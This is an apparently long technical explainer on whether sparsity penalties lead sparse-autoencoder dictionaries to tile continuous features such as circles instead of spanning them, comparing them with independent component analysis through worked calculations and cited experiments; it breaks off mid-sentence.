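# Do sparsity penalties make dictionaries of single directions tile continuous features instead of spanning them?

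## What do tiling and spanning mean for a dictionary of single directions?

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and later layers work from it. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, so each activation vector is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Many interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors encode by starting from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that every property the network encodes has a direction in that space. Such a property, for example "this text is in French", is called a *feature*. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

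A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a large language model plausibly encodes more features than that. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a small example with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. If one feature is present with strength t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves the right answer. If all three features are present equally, they cancel and the information is lost. Superposition works as long as few features occur at once, which is what "sparse" means in this literature.

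### Features that fill a curve

Some properties vary continuously, or at least come in an order, and a single direction represents them poorly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open language models, place the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order around circles, which need two dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle is not reducible, so it can't be treated as two separate features, one horizontal and one vertical. The two coordinates are not independent, because fixing the horizontal one leaves only two possible values for the vertical one. They also occur together, because both are nonzero almost everywhere on the circle.

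The *intrinsic dimension* of a curve or surface is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, since an angle is enough. The *subspace dimension*, d, is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve or surface, which is two for a circle and three for a helix. It can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track a single number, the count of characters since the last line break. Yet the average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to hold 95% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues explain the twisting as a compromise between a straight line, which would not keep 150 values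 distinct enough, and a separate perpendicular direction for each value, which would use more dimensions than necessary.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turn this picture into a general model, the *additive mixture of manifolds*. ("Manifold" is the mathematician's word for a smooth curve or surface.) Each feature i has a manifold Mᵢ in activation space, and an activation vector is the sum

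x = Σ mᵢ, taken over a small set S of active features,

where mᵢ is a point on Mᵢ. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the linear representation hypothesis comes back as a special case. Superposition occurs when the subspace dimensions of all the features add up to more than the width of the layer. Bhalla and colleagues do not assert that real networks obey the model exactly; they use it as a setting in which questions about recovery have definite answers. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with a close relative that adds noise and requires the feature subspaces to be nearly perpendicular.

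### The autoencoder and its two sparsity rules

Researchers see only the sum x. To take it apart they train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few items in a long list of directions. It has N *latents*. An encoder computes an activation for each latent, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_N a_N, with every aᵢ of length 1.

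ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit vector aᵢ is the *atom* of latent i, and the atoms make up the dictionary. N is much larger than the width of the layer. For example, Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 and 65,536 latents on Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

With that many atoms to hand, there are endless ways to rebuild any given x, and a sparsity rule has to narrow them down. The older rule is the L1 penalty. Training minimises

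‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_N|),

so every unit of activation has a price λ. The atoms must have fixed length for this to mean anything, because otherwise training could double the length of an atom, halve its activation, and cut the bill without changing the output. The other common rule is the TopK limit, which carries no price at all. The encoder keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. The budget k covers the whole input, so all the features present on a token have to share it. There are variants of both. BatchTopK applies the limit on average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold.

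Both rules treat each latent separately, and neither formula marks two atoms as belonging to the same feature. A dictionary without such groupings is *flat*.

Because of the ReLU, latent activations can't be negative. Two perpendicular vectors span a plane only when their coefficients may be negative, so two perpendicular atoms reach only a quarter of it. A positive basis is a set of vectors that reaches every point in a space using non-negative coefficients and has no redundant member. *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* (Hare and Song, 2015) restates the classical result that a positive basis of n-dimensional space has at least n + 1 members and at most 2n. A positive basis of a plane therefore has three or four members. Three directions 120° apart are enough, but covering the positive and negative sides of two perpendicular axes takes four.

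Two latents with activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ can reproduce the whole unit circle if the decoder's constant c is set to (−1, −1). But the decoder adds c on every input, so both latents would also have to fire whenever the feature is absent, just to cancel it. For a feature that is rarely present, this is a poor solution under any sparsity rule.

### One circle, two dictionaries

Take the unit circle, the points (cos θ, sin θ), as the only feature in the data.

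The first dictionary has four latents, with atoms pointing east, north, west and south. Their activations are ReLU(cos θ), ReLU(sin θ), ReLU(−cos θ) and ReLU(−sin θ). At 40°, the east latent has activation 0.77, the north latent has 0.64, and the other two are zero. Each latent is active over half the circle, and the same four reconstruct every point on it exactly, much as two signed coordinates would.

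Suppose there are 24 latents instead, with an atom every 15°. The point at 40° lies between the atoms at 30° and 45°, and activations of 0.34 and 0.67 on those two give exactly that point. A ReLU encoder is linear above its threshold, so it can't produce the exact values at every angle, but it can come close. If each latent fires only within 30° of its atom, it is inactive over five-sixths of the circle, and three or four latents are active at a time. The reconstruction is then within a fraction of a degree of the correct direction and about 4% of the correct length, and the squared error is below 0.2% of the signal.

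Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from the unit circle, using ReLU encoders and an L1 penalty. They plotted the arc on which each latent fires for dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 latents. The larger dictionaries divided the circle into shorter arcs.

Reconstruction error is close to zero for both dictionaries, so it can't distinguish them. The four latents in the spanning dictionary form a coordinate system. In the tiling dictionary, a researcher who inspects latents one at a time finds a detector for "about 45°", another for "about 60°", and so on, but can't tell from any one of them that there is a circle.

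### Spanning, shattering and dilution

Linear algebra alone does not separate the two cases either. Any two neighbouring atoms among the 24 already span the plane. The difference lies in which latents fire where, and Bhalla and colleagues build their definition around that. An autoencoder *captures* a manifold M to precision ε if there is one fixed set S* of at most d latents such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)aᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on M, with the sum taken over S* only.

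*Spanning* requires the atoms in S* to span a space that contains the manifold, and the encoder to rely on those same latents at every point. Two neighbouring atoms out of the 24 meet the first condition but not the second, because their activations are zero around most of the circle.

The limit of d latents is a little too strict for a ReLU, whose activations can't be negative. Bhalla and colleagues prove their recovery theorem for orthogonal matching pursuit, an idealised procedure that allows negative coefficients, which lets two atoms represent a circle. For non-negative activations, a fair limit is d + 1 to 2d latents, so the four-latent circle is clearly a case of spanning.

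The alternative is *tiling*, in which many latents are each active on only part of the manifold. They resemble place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in one patch of its surroundings, so the animal's position can be read from the population but not from any one cell. Tiling comes in two forms.

In *shattering*, different parts of the manifold use nearly separate sets of latents. Only one or a few latents fire at a given point, and different ones take over as the point moves along the manifold. Most pairs of latents never fire together. The number of latents then depends on the size of the manifold and the fineness of the tiles, and is not limited by d. The 24-latent circle is close to shattering, because the region where each latent fires overlaps with those of three neighbours on either side and with none of the other 17.

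In *dilution*, the sets of active latents overlap heavily from one point to the next, yet no small group accounts for the whole manifold. If the arcs in the 24-latent dictionary are widened to 150°, ten latents fire at every point, each supplying part of the reconstruction. Some pairs of latents often fire together, while others never do. Bhalla and colleagues say that dilution often involves ten times d latents in total. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by the same team at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes dilution as the state between the other two and reports that autoencoders trained on a real network are in this state.

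Bhalla and colleagues sort groups of latents into these regimes by whether pairs tend to fire together or exclude each other. They classify a group as capture if its pairs mostly fire together, shattering if they mostly exclude each other, and dilution if there is a mixture. This test can miss a good signed basis. In the four-latent circle, east and west can never fire together, and east and north fire independently of each other, so the test would not classify the group as capture. Two other measures that they use on synthetic data work better. One is the number of latents that fire on a given manifold. The other is the spread of the points on which a single latent fires, relative to the spread of the whole manifold. On the circle, the second measure is about 0.73 for the four-latent dictionary and 0.27 for the 24-latent one with 60° arcs.

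Tiling may reflect the feature itself, which can come in pieces, rather than a fault of the autoencoder. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the weekday circle, the standard example of a continuous feature, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. They also found nothing that occupies the gaps. Naming a time of day shifts the activation by at most 6.3° along the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shift it about as much. If the model uses seven states, seven latents describe it well. The unit circle has no such gaps, so it is a cleaner test of what the training rule does.

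The first question is whether the sparsity penalty causes tiling. Engels and colleagues argued in 2024 that the penalty discourages using two atoms to represent a two-dimensional feature, because both would have to be active nearly all the time, and that the autoencoder will therefore probably learn many atoms for it. This explanation is plausible, but a flat dictionary also has far more latents than dimensions, and that surplus might be enough on its own to produce tiling. Independent component analysis, an older method, is a useful contrast because it finds only as many directions as there are dimensions. The L1 penalty and the TopK limit also need separate treatment, since L1 penalizes the size of activations and TopK restricts only how many there are.

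A researcher may be able to undo tiling after training by *merging*, which means grouping the tiles and treating the span of their atoms as one feature. This looks easy on the circle, where the atoms of any two neighbouring tiles span the plane. It is harder in a real dictionary, because someone first has to find the right tiles among tens of thousands of latents, and their atoms may not lie entirely inside the feature's subspace.

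## What does independent component analysis do with a circle?

Independent component analysis (ICA) began as a way to separate mixed signals. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, a standard tutorial, introduce it with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. In symbols,

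x = As,

where x holds the recordings, s holds the sources, and A is an unknown square matrix. The sources have to be statistically independent, which means that the value of one gives no information about the others.

We can replace the recordings with an activation vector, and the columns of A are then the atoms. Because A is square, there are exactly as many atoms as dimensions, whereas a sparse autoencoder has more.

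### Centre, whiten, rotate

ICA first subtracts the mean from the data. It then whitens the data by rotating and rescaling them until all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. This turns an ellipse, for example, into a circle. The last step is to find the right rotation. Correlation can't help with this step because whitened data stay uncorrelated under any rotation.

ICA looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves. A direction that mixes several sources therefore tends to look Gaussian, and a direction that isolates one source looks least Gaussian. The classical measure is the excess kurtosis,

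kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3, for y with mean zero and variance one.

Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian, negative for flat distributions, and positive for distributions whose values are mostly near zero but occasionally large. ICA maximises its absolute value. Many implementations replace the fourth power in kurtosis with a slower-growing function such as log cosh, because a few outliers can dominate kurtosis.

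When features are rare, this search is close to a search for sparsity. A feature that equals +1 or −1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest has an excess kurtosis of 97.

Independent component analysis cannot separate two Gaussian sources. If they have equal variance, they form a round cloud with no trace of the original axes, and Hyvärinen and Oja give this as the reason why at most one source may be Gaussian. A circle is also round, so it has no preferred axes either.

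### The circle has no preferred axes

Take the unit circle (cos θ, sin θ) with every angle equally likely. The mean is zero, each coordinate has variance 1/2, and the two are uncorrelated, so whitening only multiplies both by √2:

y₁ = √2 cos θ, y₂ = √2 sin θ.

They are still dependent, though: the mean of y₁²y₂² is 1/2, where independence would require 1.

Along an axis at angle φ, the coordinate is √2 cos(θ − φ). If θ is uniform, then so is θ − φ, and the coordinate has the same distribution for every φ. Its fourth moment is 4 × 3/8 = 1.5, so the excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction. Any other measure of the distribution, such as log cosh, is also the same in every direction.

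ICA therefore returns two perpendicular directions that span the plane, at an angle that depends on the random starting point and on sampling noise. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, note that ICA is a stochastic algorithm whose runs always differ slightly. On a uniform circle, two runs can differ by any angle. Every run still finds the same plane, and both components are nonzero almost everywhere on the circle, so ICA spans the circle with two signed coordinates.

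Weekdays and months are points on a circle rather than a continuum. For m equally spaced and equally frequent points,

E[y⁴] = 3/2 + 2 × average of cos 2(θ − φ) + 1/2 × average of cos 4(θ − φ).

The averages vanish unless m divides 2 or 4, so with seven or twelve points the excess kurtosis is still −1.5 in every direction. Log cosh varies with the rotation by a few millionths for twelve points and less for seven. Both variations are far below the sampling noise in a million activations.

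ICA behaves differently when the circle has only four points. Hyvärinen and Oja use the points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) as an example of coordinates that are uncorrelated but dependent. The excess kurtosis at angle φ from the original axes is −1.5 + ½ cos 4φ, which is −1 along those axes and −2 along the diagonals. ICA correctly picks the diagonals, because along them each whitened coordinate is +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally likely, so the coordinates are independent. By the definition of Engels and colleagues, such a "circle" is reducible because it consists of two binary features.

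Uneven frequencies also break the tie, and real data are never perfectly even. Suppose one of twelve months occurs twice as often as each of the others. After centring and whitening, the absolute kurtoses of the two coordinates add up to 2.90 when an axis passes through the common month, and to 3.01 when the axes lie roughly 45° to either side of it. ICA would return the second pair. The axes then look reproducible from run to run, but they reflect only how often people mention each month.

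### Running ICA and then grouping

A researcher needs to know which two components span the circle's plane, because the plane matters more than the axes within it. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, generalised ICA to sources that are themselves multidimensional and discussed how to adapt standard ICA algorithms to them. Components may depend on each other within a source but not across sources, which suggests running ordinary ICA and then grouping the components that depend on each other.

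Suppose two circles lie in different planes of a four-dimensional space, and each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, and contributes zero otherwise. Every direction within either plane then has an excess kurtosis of 147. Because the circles are independent, a direction with weight a on one plane and b on the other, where a² + b² = 1, has an excess kurtosis of 147(a⁴ + b⁴), which falls to 73.5 for an equal mixture. ICA can therefore use kurtosis to separate the two planes, but it has no basis for choosing axes within either one.

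The grouping step uses dependence that survives whitening. For a circle present on a fraction p of inputs, each coordinate has variance p/2, and

E[y₁²y₂²] = (2/p)² × p × 1/8 = 1/(2p).

If the two components were independent, the value would be 1. At p = 0.01 it is 50, because both components are zero on 99% of inputs and both are active on the rest. In *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (1999) describe the same effect for sparse subspaces in general, where the squares of two coordinates in one subspace are positively correlated. They fitted 40 four-dimensional subspaces to small patches of wildlife photographs. Within each subspace, the basis vectors had about the same orientation and spatial frequency but very different phases. Phase is an angle, so these subspaces are a real-data example similar to the circle.

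At p = 1/2, neither the statistic nor the excess kurtosis can distinguish the circle from Gaussian noise, because the statistic equals 1 and the excess kurtosis, 3/(2p) − 3, is zero. Other nonlinear measures still detect the dependence. For example, the correlation between cos y₁ and cos y₂ is about 0.1. A high value of the statistic also doesn't prove that there is a circle. Two separate features that always appear together, with strengths that vary independently, give 1/p along their own directions, which is 100 at p = 0.01.

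Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, computed the same statistic on 300-dimensional word embeddings (fixed vectors that represent words). A component for dishes scored 1.93 with one for beer and 0.99 with one for statesmen and philosophers. Their strongest pairs mostly reflect related topics that share words, such as chemistry and genetics, rather than the two axes of one continuous feature. *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (2015) warns that correlations between squares suit data in which positive and negative values are interchangeable, such as raw sound and images, and may mean little for higher-level features. A centred circle has that symmetry, but many features in a language model probably don't.

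### When the two-step method provably works

Cardoso had numerical experiments but no proof that grouping ICA components recovers the right subspaces. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2006), in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, supplied one for certain sources. Write H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and let u₁ and u₂ be the coordinates of a two-dimensional source. Their condition is

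H(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + w₂²H(u₂) whenever w₁² + w₂² = 1.

If every source satisfies it, no rotation that mixes sources can beat the unmixed coordinates on ICA's own criterion, and only the grouping remains to be done. For a source with full rotational symmetry, all projections have the same entropy and the two sides are equal. A uniform circle qualifies. (A circle that is often absent puts a lump of probability at zero, where this kind of entropy is undefined, but a little round noise in the plane repairs that.)

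For two-dimensional sources, a weaker symmetry is enough, in which the distribution looks the same after a quarter turn. Twelve equally spaced months, blurred by noise, have this symmetry because a quarter turn moves every month onto another, but seven weekdays do not.

The method may still work on weekdays, because the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Szabó and colleagues, in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* (2007), call it an open question which sources obey the theorem. Experiments suggest that more sources obey it than the conditions cover. In *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'*, Szabó and Lőrincz (2007) mixed ten two-dimensional sources shaped like the letters A to J, most of which have no quarter-turn symmetry. They ran a standard ICA algorithm and grouped two components whenever the correlation between their cosines passed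 a threshold. This procedure doesn't require knowing the dimension of each source in advance. With 20,000 samples, the average error was 0.75% on a scale where zero is perfect separation. However, they chose the threshold with knowledge of the answer, and for the letters the largest workable value was only about twice the smallest.

These guarantees require as many dimensions as the sources need. Merging an autoencoder's latents is a similar idea, but the autoencoder has far more atoms, and they don't come from a whitened, complete basis.

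### The L1 penalty with only two atoms

Now give the L1 penalty the same restriction. Let the dictionary have two perpendicular atoms in the plane of the circle, at angle φ, and allow their coefficients to be negative. Reconstruction is exact, so only the penalty matters, and it is λ times

|cos(θ − φ)| + |sin(θ − φ)|.

The sum is 1 when the point lies on an atom and √2 when it lies halfway between two. Averaged over a uniform circle, each term contributes 2/π, for a total of 4/π ≈ 1.27 whatever the angle φ. The four-latent ReLU dictionary of the previous section gives the same sum, because each pair of opposite latents carries the positive and negative parts of one coefficient.

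If the atoms meet at some other angle β, the average rises to 4/(π sin β). L1 therefore favours perpendicular atoms, which ICA gets from whitening. Neither method determines how the atoms are rotated. With only two atoms, both methods have to span the circle.

Discrete points reveal small differences:

| Equally spaced points | Excess kurtosis as the axes rotate | Mean L1 cost as the axes rotate |
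|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 to −1 | 1 to 1.414 |
| 7 | −1.5 throughout | 1.268 to 1.276 |
| 12 | −1.5 throughout | 1.244 to 1.288 |
| Uniform circle | −1.5 throughout | 1.273 throughout |

The L1 cost varies slightly for seven and twelve points because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. For four and twelve points, the cost is lowest when the atoms pass through data points. With four points that are always present, ICA instead puts its axes on the diagonals. If the feature is present on fewer than half the inputs, a coordinate that is often zero has the higher kurtosis, so ICA also moves its axes onto the points.

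A sparsity penalty alone does not make a dictionary tile a circle, since two signed atoms are too few to tile it. A dictionary with spare atoms, which ICA lacks, can have an atom close to every point on the circle, and the L1 penalty can then fall below 4/π.

### What ICA misses in a language model

ICA also can't return more components than the layer has dimensions. For a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is 4,096 components, which would be enough for 2,048 planes if there were nothing else to represent. If the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, ICA has to mix some of them.

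Superposed features can look like a circle to ICA. Take three independent features of equal strength and rarity whose directions lie in one plane, 120° apart. ICA can find only two components in that plane. The kurtosis of a projection depends on the sum of the fourth powers of three cosines, which is 9/8 at every angle, so kurtosis is the same in every direction, as it is for a circle. If each feature has excess kurtosis κ, the mean product of the squared components is 1 + κ/6, and a grouping step would join the two components. The result would be one two-dimensional feature where there are actually three one-dimensional ones. An autoencoder with three latents for that plane could in principle separate them.

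In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) compared ICA components with autoencoder latents. They fitted ICA to a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Standard ICA often failed to converge, so they scaled every activation to length one, accepted a few unstable components, and used fewer components on difficult layers. For each component, they then found the atom with the largest absolute cosine in a public sparse autoencoder for the same layer. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.

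Most components had a partial match. In a random sample of 50 components per model, the median example had a best cosine between 0.42 and 0.44, the lowest between 0.08 and 0.10, and the highest between 0.68 and 0.75. A random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would have a best cosine of about 0.15 with 30,000 random atoms, so the median matches are clearly better than chance, but the lowest one in GPT-2 is not. The matched latent was active on the text where the ICA component was strongest in the six median and highest examples, but not in the three lowest.

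Free rotation within a plane can't explain cosines this low. If an autoencoder had two perpendicular atoms in the same plane as an ICA component, one would lie within 45° of the component, giving a cosine of at least 0.71. If it tiled the plane with atoms every 15°, the cosine would be at least 0.99. A typical value of 0.43 suggests that the two methods share subspaces of six or more dimensions, that ICA components mix superposed features, or that the methods find different features.

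Liu and Han also plotted the activations from both methods on one sentence about a visit to a bank. The strongest autoencoder latents mostly peaked on a single token or a short stretch, while several ICA components varied smoothly across related words such as "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash". Neighbouring words in a sentence are not neighbouring points on a manifold, so this only resembles the difference between tiles and coordinates. A latent that fires on one word may be detecting that word rather than tiling a continuous feature.

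## Does an L1 penalty make an autoencoder tile?

Four atoms with non-negative coefficients can span the unit circle at a mean L1 penalty of 4/π, or about 1.27. Adding atoms lowers this penalty by an amount that is easy to calculate.

### What extra atoms save

The L1 penalty is like the length of a walk from the origin to the point being reconstructed. Each active latent contributes a step in the direction of its atom, and the length of the step is its activation. For a point on the unit circle, the shortest possible walk is a single straight step of length 1, which requires an atom that points exactly at the point. If the nearest atoms lie to either side, the walk bends and the penalty is greater than 1.

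Now put n atoms at equal angles around the circle, so that neighbours are 2π/n apart, and require exact reconstruction. The cheapest walk uses only the two atoms on either side of the point. Draw a line from the origin through the middle of the gap between them, and let ψ be the angle between this line and the point. Both atoms make an angle of π/n with the line, so a step of length z advances z cos(π/n) along it. The point lies cos ψ along it. Hence

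z₁ + z₂ = cos ψ / cos(π/n),

and averaging over the gap gives

mean L1 cost = tan(π/n) / (π/n).

For large n, the excess over 1 is about π²/(3n²), so doubling the number of latents cuts it to a quarter.

| Latents on the circle | Mean L1 cost | Excess over the minimum | Total loss with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 65% | 0.146 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 27% | 0.1175 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 5.5% | 0.0997 |
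| 12 | 1.023 | 2.3% | 0.0970 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.6% | 0.0955 |
| 48 | 1.001 | 0.1% | 0.0951 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.0950 |

The last column does not require exact reconstruction. Under an L1 penalty, the best code's reconstruction always falls slightly short of the point, because closing the remaining gap would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. The figures are for the loss ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), with the activations that minimize it at every point.

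Tiling with more latents always lowers the total loss, but the gains soon become very small. Going from four latents to eight lowers the loss by 15%, while going from 24 to 48 lowers it by 0.4%. With the best activations, at most two latents are active at any point and each latent fires only between its two neighbours, which is close to shattering.

Tiling can reduce the L1 penalty more in higher dimensions, but it also takes many more latents to do so. A signed basis, with one latent for the positive side of each axis and one for the negative side, has 1.5 times the minimum penalty on a sphere in three dimensions and 2.33 times the minimum in eight. As atoms are added, the excess over the minimum shrinks with the square of the distance between neighbouring atoms, and n atoms on a sphere in d dimensions are roughly n^(−1/(d−1)) apart. In eight dimensions, ten times as many latents only halve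 the excess.

### Why a basis is not the cheapest dictionary

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this. They take a feature whose activation vectors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace. The dictionary starts as an orthonormal basis of that subspace, so it can already reach every point. Coefficients may be negative, and every input gets the coefficients that minimise

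½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(sum of absolute coefficients).

The axes are perpendicular, so we can work out each coefficient separately. The best coefficient is the point's coordinate moved towards zero by λ, or zero if the coordinate is within λ of zero. For example, the point at 45° on the unit circle has coordinates (0.707, 0.707). With λ = 0.1, its coefficients are (0.607, 0.607), which leaves a residual of (0.1, 0.1). The residual points along the diagonal and has length 0.141.

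Suppose we add a third atom along the diagonal. A small activation z on it reduces the error term by about 0.141z and adds 0.1z to the penalty, so the latent should switch on. In general, a new latent stays off only if the dot product of its atom with the residual is at most λ in absolute value. Dalili and Mahdavi call this condition the inactivity certificate.

Their Theorem 2 shows that every new direction in the subspace violates the certificate somewhere. Write c for the new atom's coordinates in the basis. On inputs whose coordinates have the same signs as those of c and are all larger than λ in size, the dot product is

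λ(|c₁| + … + |c_d|).

For a unit vector, the sum in brackets is greater than 1 unless the vector lies along an axis. The theorem requires λ to be below t/√d so that some inputs have all their coordinates above λ.

Proposition 2 turns the violation into a guaranteed saving. The average loss falls by at least

(λ²/2) × (|c₁| + … + |c_d| − 1)² × P,

where P is the share of inputs that meet the conditions above. For the diagonal atom on the unit circle with λ = 0.1, the bracket is 0.414 and P is 0.218, so the guaranteed saving is 0.00019. That is only 0.16% of the loss of 0.1175, but the bound is very loose. The proof leaves the two old coefficients unchanged and gives the new atom an activation of just 0.041. If all three coefficients can change, the new atom takes over most of the work in its part of the circle, and the loss falls by 0.0089, or about 8%.

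An autoencoder's width is fixed before training, so it is fairer to compare dictionaries of the same size. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore consider a basis padded with copies of its own vectors, which spans the space perfectly and leaves the extra capacity unused. They prove that this dictionary is not a local minimum, because turning one copy by any angle towards the diagonal lowers the loss. On the unit circle with λ = 0.1, a 1° turn lowers it by about 0.0004. The atoms span the plane both before and after the turn, so the reduction comes entirely from the penalty and the shrinkage it causes.

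Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, follows the same logic to its end. Suppose the number of latents is unlimited, and two latents with different atoms are active on the same data point. A single latent whose atom points straight at the data point could replace them at a lower L1 cost with the same reconstruction. In the best possible dictionary, each data point therefore needs only one latent of its own. Data points can share a latent if they lie on the same ray, which is a half-line starting at the decoder's constant c. Points closer to c than λ need no latent at all. (Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ next to an unhalved squared error, which gives λ the same meaning as in Dalili and Mahdavi's formula.)

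The number of useful latents therefore depends on the number of rays in the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four ever became active, one for each arm. A circle centred on c has a different ray for every point, so no finite number of latents is enough. Dorrell also shows that another latent could help exactly when some residual is longer than λ. With n atoms on a circle, the residual between two atoms has length λ/cos(π/n), which exceeds λ for every n.

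Both analyses assume ideal codes, the best activations an optimiser can find for each input separately. A sparse autoencoder instead computes its activations in one pass through its encoder. Dalili and Mahdavi point out that the loss with ideal codes is a lower limit on the loss of every autoencoder with the same decoder. Adding atoms lowers this limit, but a trained autoencoder may not get any closer to it.

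### What trained autoencoders do

On the unit circle, the experiments agree with the theory. In runs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, Michaud and colleagues found that finer tiling slightly reduced the total loss, and that the loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents. The polygon calculation gives a similar number, since the excess L1 penalty is only 0.6% at 24 latents.

They then trained ReLU autoencoders on hollow hyperspheres, which have more dimensions but still have every point at distance 1 from the origin. Training used λ = 0.1 and ran for 12,000 steps on batches of 2,048 points. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension six to eight, it fell roughly as n^(−0.05) between 100 and 10,000 latents, so each tenfold increase in latents lowered the loss by about 11%.

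Dalili and Mahdavi trained ReLU autoencoders with 256 latents on a circle, a sphere and a helix, each placed in a 64-dimensional space with 5% noise. The atoms again specialised in local regions. Their plots of activation against position for the circle and the helix also showed that individual latents fired on limited stretches of the curve.

In all these data sets, the points in any given direction lie at essentially one distance from the origin. This is true of the helix too if its axis passes through the origin, although the distance changes along the curve. In their last experiment, Michaud and colleagues instead sampled points from a thick shell, with distances from the origin between 0.5 and 2, to imitate a feature that can be weakly or strongly present. The gain from tiling disappeared, and the loss levelled off at about 2d latents, which would be four in two dimensions and 16 in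 eight.

They suggest that these autoencoders had learned a signed basis. This is plausible, since a signed basis has exactly 2d latents, but they infer it from where the curve flattens, not from inspecting the atoms. They consider the result arguably their most important observation, because strength probably varies in real networks too.

Autoencoders with JumpReLU gave the same result, but this is a weak check on the penalty because the experiment changed the activation function and left the penalty almost unchanged. Michaud and colleagues trained them with a sparsity cost based on the tanh function, which normally levels off for large activations and so comes closer than L1 to counting active latents. But with their settings the cost of an activation z is tanh(0.1z), which is within about 1% of the L1 cost 0.1z for activations up to 2.

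### Why does the loss level off?

The L1 penalty alone can't explain the levelling-off. Doubling every point's distance from the origin doubles the penalty on every exact code, so a finer dictionary has the same relative advantage at every radius. In Dorrell's terms, the thick shell has the same rays as the hollow sphere, and the same dictionary is best for both.

Dalili and Mahdavi's condition on λ does not explain it either. Michaud and colleagues do not halve the squared error, so their λ = 0.1 corresponds to 0.05 in Dalili and Mahdavi's formula. The smallest radius in the shell is 0.5, and 0.05 is less than 0.5/√d for any d below 100. Ideal codes would therefore benefit from extra atoms everywhere in the shell.

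Adding latents beyond a signed basis would lower the loss substantially if the codes were ideal. For the two-dimensional shell with radii spread evenly from 0.5 to 2, and the loss that Michaud and colleagues used, a signed basis has a mean loss of 0.154. An unlimited number of latents would reduce it to 0.1225, about a fifth lower.

A more likely cause is the encoder. With ideal codes, the activation of a latent depends on which other latents are active. Dorrell derives the rule, which for atoms of length 1 and no decoder constant is

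zᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ · x − λ − Σ (aᵢ · aⱼ) zⱼ), with the sum taken over all other latents j.

The last term makes latents with similar atoms inhibit one another. If one latent accounts for most of the input, its neighbours stay off. A standard encoder has no such term, because it computes each activation directly from x.

Dorrell notes that a one-layer encoder can produce ideal codes if all the atoms are perpendicular, or if no two atoms have a positive dot product. A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d atoms that meet the second condition, as in a signed basis. The loss in the shell therefore levels off at 2d atoms, the largest dictionary for which a one-layer encoder can still be ideal.

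This can't be the whole explanation, since one-layer encoders do tile hollow circles and spheres with many more than 2d latents. On those data, a threshold can stand in for inhibition. Suppose a latent fires when the component of x along its atom exceeds a threshold b. At radius t and angle φ from the atom, that component is t cos φ, so the latent fires where

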